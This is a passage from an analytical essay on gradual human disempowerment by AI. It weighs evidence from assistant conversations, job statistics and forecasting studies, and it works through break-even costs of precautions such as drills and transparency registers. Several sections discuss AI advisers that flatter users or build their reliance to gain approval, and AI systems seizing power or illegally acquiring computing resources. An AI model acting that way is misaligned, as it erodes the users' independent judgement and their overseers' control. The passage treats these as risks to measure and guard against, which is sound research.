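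Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations overall, even when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of regretted actions, however, got a thumbs-up much less often than average. In a separate test, the researchers used a preference model, which scores answers during an AI system's training, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed how often they were disempowering, so training with such a model might not remove disempowering answers.

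The study covers only one company's assistant. It also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same person becomes more dependent over time. The classifier makes mistakes, so the rates for severe cases are approximate. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "severe" rating counts as within one level even if the human chose "moderate".

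### From individual users to society

These findings are weak evidence about society's future, partly because people can see their situation accurately and still be powerless to change it. The study's definition of disempowerment also excludes the loss of a skill, unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Under this definition, a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

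The estimate also depends on who the users are and whether they all change in the same direction. One finance minister who can't judge an assistant's advice might have a large effect on how a country is run, while a thousand people who let an assistant write their break-up messages have little. If an assistant misleads 76,000 people a day, the political effects add up if it nudges them all towards the same opinion, but many could cancel out if it misleads each person differently. The study counts how often distortion could occur but doesn't measure whether it pushes users in the same direction.

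A snapshot can also miss growing reliance. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models this with a simple rule. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser. After each exchange:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.1, δ is 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance. Then ε is 10% after one exchange and about 60% after ten, and levels off at about 83%. A test of new users would therefore detect little of the reliance that develops later.

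The adviser's behaviour can also depend on the length of the relationship. In one of the paper's examples, an adviser that maximises the user's approval builds up reliance in sessions of 16 exchanges but never in sessions of 15. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, but this result is still a good reason to follow the same users for years.

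### Missing white-collar jobs

Labour statistics cover whole populations, so they come closer to measuring society. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers think employers never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

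The size of the gap depends on the trend line. If other factors had lowered annual white-collar employment growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point after 2019, they would explain the whole gap. The researchers mention high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

The comparison between industries is stronger evidence. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job adverts for entry-level positions was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. High interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern, though the industries that use AI most may also have over-hired most during the pandemic. If interest rates fall over the next few years and white-collar hiring recovers while AI use keeps growing, AI was probably not the main cause.

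The data may also miss some of the gains. The report's subtitle, in the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* list, describes AI as narrowing entry to office careers but also "opening new routes between jobs". Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard statistics can be poor at capturing the jobs that new technologies create.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. The difference between these figures is not AI's net effect on jobs, because the first leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and the second covers work that ends when the buildings are finished. In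 June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

Announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. This drop is little evidence either way about whether AI can replace many of these workers. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so a low count in October would be likely in either case.

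Losing a job can harm workers for a long time. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most. But Goldman found similar harm after other technological changes of the past 40 years, and those changes did not end most people's influence. The finding matters for the workers and for welfare policy, but its likelihood ratio for disempowerment is close to 1. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession. This adds little to the figures on entry-level adverts, because both reflect weak demand for junior staff.

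### How far these findings move the estimate

The percentages below are illustrative judgements, because nobody has measured how probable each finding would be with and without disempowerment. The middle columns give each finding's probability in futures where most people have lost most of their influence by 2100, and in futures where they have not.

| Finding | If people lose their influence | If they do not | Likelihood ratio |
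|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 could severely distort a user's beliefs | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Moderate or severe potential rose during 2025 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Users rate these conversations above average | 80% | 65% | 1.23 |
| 1.5 million white-collar jobs are missing | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Companies blamed few layoffs on AI in October 2026 | 60% | 70% | 0.86 |

The first ratio is close to 1 because almost any assistant with millions of users would sometimes mislead people badly. The ratings deserve a little more weight because they bear on whether customers will reward honest AI, one of the offsetting forces Tom Davidson relies on. The ratio for missing jobs can't be much higher, because AI could replace many office workers in futures where people keep their political power.

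If all five findings were independent, they would raise the estimate from 20% to about 29%. But the second and third come from the same feedback data, and both labour findings reflect the same weak hiring and the same employers' decisions, so a rise to about 25% seems fairer. Someone who began at 2% would end up below 3%, so these findings do almost nothing to bring the two estimates closer.

None of these observations shows whether a loss of influence would be permanent. Nobody can observe permanence, and data from the first years of AI adoption are especially far from settling the question.

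### Two world views that fit the same past

The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this problem will persist as data accumulate. It contrasts AI with an asteroid. Astronomers may start with different opinions about whether an asteroid will hit Earth, but their estimates converge as they measure its orbit.

The essay compares two views of the future of AI. Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a mocking parable in which it is more like an approaching asteroid. Both views fit everything that has happened so far, because neither implies that a catastrophe should already have occurred. According to the essay, another safe year therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and people keep the opinions they started with.

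The essay's claim that this would still be true after a thousand years of safe AI goes too far. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year on the alarming view and almost no chance on the reassuring view. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 82% on the alarming view, so they should lower someone's confidence in that view from 20% to about 17%. Fifty such years should lower it from 20% to about 8%. However, people who expect the danger to begin only when AI reaches a certain level of ability can reasonably ignore the years before then.

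The essay also argues that the same event can push rival camps in opposite directions. Suppose a company's new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. One camp concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it. The other expects the shock to make governments regulate AI in time. If the first camp starts at 20% and gives the event a likelihood ratio of 2, its estimate rises to 33%, while if the second starts at 5% and gives it a ratio of 0.5, its estimate falls to 2.6%. Both camps have done the arithmetic correctly, but their estimates now differ by a factor of 13 instead of 4.

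Slow harms have the same problem. Suppose taxes on AI grow until they provide most of a government's revenue. Someone who shares Davidson's view might be relieved that the state can now support people without jobs, while someone who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues might worry that it no longer needs its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, raises the second concern and therefore recommends passing such a tax early, while governments still have an incentive to look after citizens.

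The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. Its example for a sudden takeover is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. If the camps expect such events at different rates, even years without one can bring their estimates closer together.

### Whether slow harms leave traces

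A defender of forecasting could reply that the essay is about sudden catastrophes, and that slow ones give people more to observe. Someone who expects AI to seize power in a single week may predict an ordinary world until that week, but someone who expects gradual disempowerment should predict that, perhaps decades before it is complete, wages will fall as a share of income, officials will stop questioning AI advice, and attempts to take work back from machines will fail.

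Gradual disempowerment would be easier to observe in the economy than in politics. Statistical offices already publish figures on wages and tax revenue, but elections can continue while representatives merely ratify what AI systems recommend, as *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes. Researchers would therefore need to measure whether representatives can still reject a recommendation.

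The reply is weakest for culture, because AI could change the preferences people would use to judge what they had lost. *Memetic Capture* concludes that boycotts, public consultations and elections might not reveal a problem. This objection is weaker against experiments that compare users of different AI systems, because researchers can detect a change in opinions without asking anyone whether they mind it.

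The evidence can also be ambiguous. EleutherAI, a research group, modelled whether people keep control of advanced AI. It found that observed misbehaviour usually rises when people lose control, but that every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same. Early automation could likewise raise wages in both good and bad futures.

The sceptics and worried experts in the adversarial collaboration described earlier had broadly similar expectations for the next few years, so observing those years would do little to settle their disagreement. Slow harms give forecasters more chances to learn, but only if they look for observations that the two sides predict differently.

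### Choosing indicators by how much they would change the estimate

A dramatic warning sign can be a poor indicator if it almost never appears. Suppose a forecaster at 20% can choose between two questions. The first is whether AI systems will prevent a twentieth of a country's voters from taking part in a national election. The second is whether officials will approve most of the errors that researchers secretly plant in AI advice. All the probabilities are invented:

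| | Voters excluded | Planted errors approved |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if people lose their influence | 2% | 70% |
| Probability if they do not | 0.1% | 35% |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of observing it | 0.5% | 42% |
| Estimate if it happens | 83% | 33% |
| Estimate if it does not | 19.7% | 10% |
| Average change in the estimate | 0.6 points | 11 points |

The first event would be far more alarming, but the forecaster will almost certainly learn nothing by waiting for it. The second question is about 18 times as informative on average, and a reassuring answer to it matters nearly as much as a worrying one.

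The Forecasting Research Institute used this idea to choose questions about human extinction caused by AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters between 2022 and 2023. The interviewers asked each person which events would substantially change their estimate, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. In a conditional tree, each branch shows how the final probability would change if an event did or did not happen.

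The researchers then asked eight sceptical superforecasters how likely selected events were and how much each event would change their estimates. They used the answers to calculate each question's "value of information", a logarithmic version of the average change in the table above. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were about nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. Even so, the best question in the study would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average.

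One of the most useful questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would restrict people's rights on a large scale. The researchers called this an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". Any of several events would count, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or limiting internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months.

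Both superforecasters and a separate group of concerned experts ranked this first among the questions about 2030. On average, the superforecasters thought such an event would make extinction 13.4 times as likely, and the experts thought 1.9 times. Multiplying each group's average estimate by its factor would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.25% to about 3.4% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 32%. The ratio between the two estimates would fall from 67 to about 10.

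Another question, about whether it would become feasible to create pathogens capable of causing extinction, had the effect that the February 2026 essay warns about. The superforecasters thought a "yes" would make extinction by AI 1.9 times as likely, while the experts' answers implied it would be 0.8 times as likely.

The numbers deserve little weight. Only four to six experts answered each question, and one person's strong opinion helped the question about administrative disempowerment reach the top. The participants were also forecasting extinction, and they formed their views before the rapid AI progress of the past three years. The method is still useful for slow harms because it makes people state in advance how much each answer would change their minds.

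### A short list of indicators

The indicators below focus mainly on the later steps of the chain, where evidence is scarcest. The thresholds are proposals. Forecasters with opposing views would need to agree on them, and on whether each result should raise or lower the estimate, before anyone collected the data.

| Area | Indicator | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of US output, long about 60% | It falls below 50% and stays there for five years | It stays near 60% for five years after AI can do most office work |
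| Economy | Firms that try to take work back from AI | Most give up because they can no longer find people able to do it | Most succeed within a year at a cost they can bear |
| State | Share of government revenue from taxes on wages and consumer spending, alongside political rights | The share halves, and governments then restrict voting, protest or the courts | The share halves, and these rights remain intact for ten years |
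| State | Errors that researchers plant in AI advice to officials | Officials approve most of them | Officials reject most of them and can explain why |
| Culture | Political opinions of people who use randomly assigned AI assistants for a year, compared with people who use none | Opinions move towards those of the assigned assistant and stay there after the year ends | The groups' opinions remain alike |
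| Culture | Users' ratings of flattering and critical advice, six months later | Users still prefer flattery after seeing the results | Users switch to assistants that tell them when they are wrong |

The revenue indicator includes political rights because the two camps interpret AI taxes in opposite ways. Both should worry more if governments restrict rights once they no longer need people's taxes, and less if rights survive. Planting errors in the AI's advice helps distinguish officials who follow it because it is good from those who can no longer judge it.

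Taking work back from AI is the only indicator on the list that directly tests whether people still have what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls realistic means to restore their influence. A few successes would show that some means still exist, though not that people could always recover. Repeated failures would be more worrying than a high level of AI use.

The experiment with assistants includes a group without one because every assistant might push people in the same direction, in which case comparing only users of different assistants would show no effect. The experiment would still miss influence that reaches everyone through friends, schools and the news, so a null result should lower the estimate less than a clear effect would raise it.

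Forecasters should also avoid counting related failures twice. Suppose officials approve most of the planted errors and most firms fail to take work back, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the results were independent, together they would raise a 20% estimate to 50%. If the same loss of human skill caused both, the estimate should stay much closer to the 33% that one result alone would give.

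## When is a cheap precaution worth taking without an agreed probability?

Most of these indicators would take years to produce an answer, and forecasters who start at 2% and 40% will probably still disagree afterwards. They can still support the same precaution if it is cheap enough for its expected benefit to exceed its cost at both probabilities.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of a harm without the precaution, and let L be the loss if the harm happens, expressed in money. The expected loss is then pL. A precaution that removes a fraction r of this loss saves rpL on average, so if it costs C, it pays when rpL is greater than C. Dividing both sides by rL gives:

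p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose a government could spend $100 million on drills in which ministries work without their AI systems, and the drills would reduce a $10 trillion loss by 0.1%. Then rL is $10 billion, and the break-even probability is $100 million / $10 billion, or 1%.

Someone who puts the risk at 2% expects the drills to save $200 million, which is twice their cost. Someone at 40% expects them to save $4 billion. Their estimates differ by a factor of 20, but both should pay for the drills without first agreeing on the risk. Someone at 0.1% expects a saving of only $10 million and should refuse. For that person to find the drills worthwhile, they would have to cost less than a tenth as much or work more than ten times as well.

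In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends that US agencies that can't quantify a rule's benefits ask how large those benefits would have to be to justify the costs, a method called "breakeven analysis". This helps to fill a gap in official practice. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to US rule-making since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes harms without reliable probabilities as its major blind spot.

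In the formula, p and L have to describe the same outcome. The forecaster who imagined 1,000 futures gave a 40% chance that most people would lose most of their influence by 2100, and a 2% chance of a permanent and bad loss for all humans. If the $10 trillion is the value of the permanent and bad loss, p is 2%.

The $10 trillion figure is itself a judgement. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so $10 trillion is equivalent to about a million deaths. That seems low if all of humanity permanently loses influence, though it might be too high if people reverse the loss within a decade.

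The loss also has to be discounted to its value today, because it may come much later. If the loss would be worth $10 trillion in 50 years, and a government discounts the future by 1% a year, it is worth about $6 trillion now and the break-even probability rises to about 1.7%. OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer from the White House office that reviews regulations, tells agencies to limit their analysis to the period they can reasonably predict, which could exclude nearly all of the loss from gradual disempowerment.

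A different difficulty, raised by a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that it is hard to define a world in which nobody reduces the risk, because companies make AI more controllable as part of ordinary product development. The break-even calculation avoids this difficulty because it compares the future with this one precaution to the future without it, and both include whatever else companies and governments would do.

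### When nobody knows how well the precaution works

People argue about p, but they often know even less about r. If the drills still cost $100 million and the loss is still $10 trillion, the break-even probability depends on r as follows:

| Share of the loss that the drills remove | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 100% |

If r is actually 0.01%, someone who puts the probability of disempowerment at 2% should reject the drills. If r is 0.001%, the drills break even only if disempowerment is certain. Nobody has measured r for any precaution against gradual disempowerment, and nobody could measure it directly, for the same reasons that nobody can test the harm in advance. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear which interventions are best.

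*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) shows that the best level of spending depends heavily on how effectively it reduces the risk. The paper is about extinction, which is easier to price than diffuse harms because policymakers already put a value on lives. Its main case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, that unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year.

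The best amount to spend would be zero if spending were five times less effective, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones's condition for spending anything implies a break-even probability of about 0.3%. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The share of the risk that spending could remove ranged from none to all of it, which reflects almost complete uncertainty about that share. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly those with a small risk or an ineffective remedy.

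A forecaster who is unsure about r can use its average, but only if r is unrelated to p. Suppose two kinds of future are equally likely. In one, governments are careful, disempowerment has a 2% chance and drills remove 0.2% of the loss. In the other, governments are careless, disempowerment has a 38% chance and drills achieve nothing because officials don't take them seriously. The averages are 20% for p and 0.1% for r, and multiplying them by the $10 trillion loss gives a saving of $2 billion. But the drills work only where disempowerment is unlikely, so the true expected saving is 0.5 × 2% × 0.2% × $10 trillion, or $200 million.

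### When the precaution may do harm

A precaution can also cause damage. OIRA tells agencies to count "countervailing risks", such as the effect on safety when stricter fuel-economy standards change the design of light trucks. If a measure has a probability q of causing a separate harm worth H, the condition becomes:

p > (C + qH) / (rL)

Suppose the drills have a 5% chance of causing a $2 billion failure, perhaps because a benefits office can't pay people for a week. This adds $100 million to the expected cost and raises the break-even probability from 1% to 2%. The person who estimates 40% should still support the drills, but the person who estimates 2% no longer has a reason to.

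The break-even probability is higher if the measure could make disempowerment itself worse, as state controls on manipulative AI content might. Suppose a measure has an 80% chance of removing 0.1% of the loss and a 20% chance of adding 0.1%. On average it removes 0.06%, so the break-even probability is about 1.7%. If it had a 20% chance of adding 0.4% instead, the average effect would be zero, and no probability of disempowerment could justify the measure.

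If the bad case would add 0.5% to the loss, the measure adds 0.02% on average. Someone who puts the risk of disempowerment at 2% should expect the measure to do $40 million of harm, and someone who puts it at 40% should expect $800 million. So the people most worried about disempowerment have the most reason to check whether a measure could backfire.

### What different decision rules require

Maximising expected value requires at least a rough idea of p, r, L and C. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that it is uncertain whether AI policies will help or harm, and by how much. They also doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom. Break-even analysis only partly answers these objections, because it requires us to judge only whether p is above 1%, but we still need r.

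#### The precautionary principle

Governments have often turned to the precautionary principle when they lack probabilities. The United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but judging whether a measure is cost-effective still requires estimating what it would achieve.

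A group of scientists, officials and activists agreed on a much stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and wanted whoever proposes an activity to carry the burden of proof. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this version "leads in no direction at all", because every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. For example, if a ministry were considering AI for disability claims, a rule against risky steps would forbid both using it, which might erode officials' judgement, and refusing it, which might leave sick people waiting months longer for money.

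Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses from a new technology more than the benefits they would miss without it, and they forget that regulation has side effects. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof makes firms research the dangers of their products. That is a good reason to apply the strong version to a chemical, which its manufacturer can test, but a much weaker reason to apply it to gradual disempowerment, because no company could show by experiment that its assistant will not contribute to a loss of human influence decades from now.

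Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would keep the burden of proof on the proposer, but only where the harm is systemic and could mean total, irreversible ruin. Gradual disempowerment would qualify if it were worldwide and permanent. But the rule applies even when the risk is only suspected, so people would still have to agree on how much suspicion is reasonable.

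The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin give a more precise reason for caution, which *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes. If people understand one option well but the other involves "unknown unknowns", and most surprises are unpleasant, then an analysis of only the known risks will make the second option look too good. This argument favours keeping trained staff over handing their work to AI, since governments have long experience of employing people. It also counts against some precautions, such as the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing to represent people's interests, because these could also have unforeseen effects.

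#### Choosing without probabilities

Another approach is to compare how each option performs in different futures. The invented figures below show each option's costs plus losses, in billions of dollars. The ban, which would keep AI out of most government and business decisions, costs $2 trillion and prevents 60% of the loss.

| Option | If people would keep their influence anyway | If they would otherwise lose it |
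|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10,000 |
| Drills | 0.1 | 9,990.1 |
| Ban | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Someone who maximises expected value would do nothing if p is below 1%, choose the drills between 1% and about 33%, and choose the ban above that. Someone who follows the maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the ban even if the chance of disempowerment is one in a million. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which considers harms whose probabilities nobody knows, finds maximin tempting but warns of serious problems when avoiding the worst case is very expensive, gives up large benefits or creates new uncertain risks. A broad ban on AI could have all three effects.

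*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making, in which planners test strategies against hundreds of plausible futures and look for strategies that perform acceptably in many of them. The planners don't have to agree on a forecast, but they still need a model of what each strategy would do in each future and a standard for acceptable performance.

Whether a precaution passes can depend on the standard. The drills pass if a measure only has to waste less than $1 billion in the good future and help a little in the bad one. They fail if it has to make the bad future tolerable, because a loss of $9,990 billion is hardly better than one of $10,000 billion. A planner using the stricter standard would have to look for a combination of measures.

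#### Helping even if the risk is negligible

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Such policies pay for themselves through side benefits. If B is the value of those benefits, the break-even condition becomes:

p > (C − B) / (rL)

If the drills also prepared ministries for cyberattacks and power cuts, and that preparation was worth $90 million, the break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.1%. If the side benefits were worth more than $100 million, the drills would be worth holding even if disempowerment were impossible, so everyone could support them without discussing p.

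However, this test is too strict to require of every precaution. A smoke alarm is useless in a house that never catches fire, but people buy one because fires are likely enough and alarms are cheap. A government that used only Narayanan and Kapoor's test would reject the drills if their side benefits were worth $90 million, even with a 40% chance of disempowerment.

A policy can also pass the test and still be harmful if the risk is high. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help in that case. In a later essay, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open releases of AI models, which would spread power more widely if AI develops like earlier technologies. But they acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control. For gradual disempowerment, competition could reduce the power of a few companies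 while increasing the pressure on every firm to replace its staff.

High risks can also mean less time to act. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. If this is right, a precaution that takes 20 years to work would achieve little, though it might be useful if AI progresses more slowly. A better test is whether a precaution does some good at both the lowest and highest probabilities that informed people hold.

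| Rule | What people need to know | Verdict on the $100 million drills |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Roughly how likely and how large the loss is, and what the drills would achieve | Yes if p is above 1% |
| Weak precautionary principle | Whether the harm is serious or irreversible, and whether the drills are cost-effective | Yes if they are cost-effective |
| Strong precautionary principle | Whether AI use might cause the harm | Not enough, because users of AI would have to prove it safe |
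| Doing tolerably well in many futures | The result in each future, and what counts as tolerable | Yes by a lenient standard, no by a strict one |
| Helping even if the risk is negligible | The costs and side benefits | Only if the side benefits exceed $100 million |

### Which proposed precautions are cheap

Kulveit and colleagues propose many measures against gradual disempowerment but do not estimate their costs, so the sorting below is a judgement. It takes reversibility into account because a government risks less by trying a measure it can easily cancel.

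| Proposal | Cost | Benefit if the risk is negligible | Ease of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Low | Better statistics on work and government | Easy |
| Transparency about AI in government | Low for most departments | Courts and voters can find mistakes | Easy |
| Keeping people able to do key tasks | Low for drills, high for keeping full teams | Protection against outages and cyberattacks | Easy |
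| Required human oversight | High where decisions are frequent or fast | Reviewers catch some errors | Harder once laws and jobs depend on it |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Possibly very high | Money for public services | Hard once budgets depend on them |

Measurement comes closest to passing every test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex new laws are, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Employing 200 researchers at $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year. But r could be close to zero if governments ignore the results.

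Transparency about government AI is more directly useful. A public register could list which systems advise on benefits, policing or new laws, who can overrule them, and how often officials do. Narayanan and Kapoor think transparency helps reduce risk whichever view of AI is right, although they mainly mean transparency from developers. The register would be harder to apply to the security services, which have good reasons to keep some systems secret.

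The cost of keeping people able to do key tasks depends on how many people and which tasks. If 20,000 officials earning $100,000 a year each spent a week on drills, their time would cost about $40 million. Keeping a full human team alongside every AI system would cost almost as much as not using AI. Drills could focus on tasks that a country can't interrupt for long, such as paying pensions, running courts and controlling the power grid.

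Kulveit and colleagues also suggest subsidising human participation in important sectors, which is riskier. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (2026), a paper on testing policy simulations, distinguishes "capture", where organised groups redirect a policy's money or powers to themselves, from "gaming", where people comply in form while avoiding the intended effect. A subsidy for human work is vulnerable to both, since a profession could lobby to have its own jobs declared essential, and a firm could collect the money for employing people who do nothing that matters.

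Required human oversight can be expensive, though it often looks cheap because a law can require it in one sentence. Suppose a law requires people to check a billion AI decisions a year. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, the checking would cost about $3.3 billion. At ten seconds each, it would cost only about $110 million, but reviewers could do little more than click "approve". Firms would have a strong reason to choose the ten-second version. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the incentive to get around a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices.

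Oversight may still be worth trying. *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* points out that treating every uncertainty as a reason to block a policy would rule out some policies that deserve a trial. A government could begin with a few serious decisions, such as detaining people or ending their benefits, and plant errors to see whether reviewers find them.

Taxes on AI revenue are the hardest to classify. The money raised is mostly a transfer from companies to the government, so the cost to society is the useful work that AI would have done without the tax, plus the expense of collecting it. This cost could be small for a low tax and enormous for a high one. The only country to tax AI may also lose business to others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least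 influence.

The tax could also make the state less dependent on its citizens, which could increase the loss it was meant to reduce. If so, a high p would not make the tax a better idea. Taxing AI may be justified for other reasons, such as replacing lost income tax, but not as a cheap precaution.

A precaution can have drawbacks other than its price. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a policy harder to justify: restricting people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdening people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and bypassing normal lawmaking. A law requiring private firms to keep people in charge has at least the first feature, while measurement, drills and a register of government AI can avoid all three.

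They prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they should have made it clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. In May 2026, they noted that the US federal government had yet to take concrete steps even on transparency and auditing, even though people on both sides of the AI debate support these measures.

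### Objections to cheap precautions

Without a limit on L, the break-even probability can be made as small as anyone likes. Raising the loss from $10 trillion to $10 quadrillion, perhaps by counting future generations, lowers the break-even probability for the drills from 1% to 0.001%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

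The case for the drills does not depend on this, because it values the loss at no more than a million lives and needs a probability above 1%, well within the range that informed people give. Jones likewise finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most scenarios without counting future generations. Very large values of L also magnify the damage if a measure backfires, so they can't justify a measure when nobody knows whether it would help or hurt.

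But the objection does show that the same calculation can justify much more than cheap precautions. Someone who puts p at 40% and L at $10 trillion expects to lose $4 trillion, and should support measures far more expensive than drills. Someone who puts p at 2% can agree with them that the drills are worth having, but disagree about whether they are enough.

Many cheap measures can also add up to an expensive programme. Two hundred measures at $100 million each would cost $20 billion. If each removed 0.1% of the remaining loss, together they would remove about 18%, and the programme would break even at a probability of about 1.1%. But if most of them protected against the same failures, they might remove only 5% together, and the break-even probability would rise to 4%. The person who puts the probability at 2% would then be right to reject the programme, even after accepting every measure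 separately.

Governments should therefore apply the calculation to the whole package, and to each new measure given those already in place. They should also count the burden of the rules themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened the US government's ability to act. A weakened government is less able to protect its citizens' influence, so too many safeguards could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Expiry dates would help, because officials would have to defend each measure again before renewing it.

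A cheap measure can do harm by making people feel safe enough to neglect a stronger one. If the cheap measure's benefit is small, even a slight drop in the stronger measure's chances can cancel it. Suppose a stronger law would remove 5% of the loss. If the drills make politicians one percentage point less likely to pass it, this cancels half of the drills' benefit and raises their break-even probability from 1% to 2%. A drop of two percentage points cancels the whole benefit. These figures leave out the cost of the law.

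A precaution could also make stronger measures more likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, but think they may be important steps towards better solutions. Failed drills, for instance, could persuade a parliament to pass the stronger law. Measures that can reveal failure seem less likely to give false comfort than measures that only require a signature. A ministry that holds easy drills and publishes only the successes would lose this advantage.

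The last difficulty is that those who pay for a precaution may not be those who benefit. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but thought developers and governments had the most responsibility for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a source of misaligned incentives. A company would bear the whole cost of an independent audit but receive only a small part of the benefit, so it may not commission one even if p is far above the break-even probability for society.

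The same problem arises between countries. If the $10 trillion loss is worldwide and a quarter of it would fall on the United States, an American government that counts only its own citizens has a break-even probability of 4% instead of 1%. OIRA tells agencies to concentrate on effects within the United States and report others separately. A country that would bear 1% of the loss could not justify paying for the drills by itself even if disempowerment were certain, unless the drills protected its own citizens more than other people. If countries shared the cost in proportion to what they stood to lose, each would have a break-even probability of 1%.

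## Is it better to act now or to wait for clearer evidence?

A government that thinks a precaution is worth taking still has to decide when to take it. If it waits ten years, it will know more about whether people are losing influence to AI. It may then avoid taking an unnecessary precaution, but it may also find that a necessary one no longer works.

### The case for waiting

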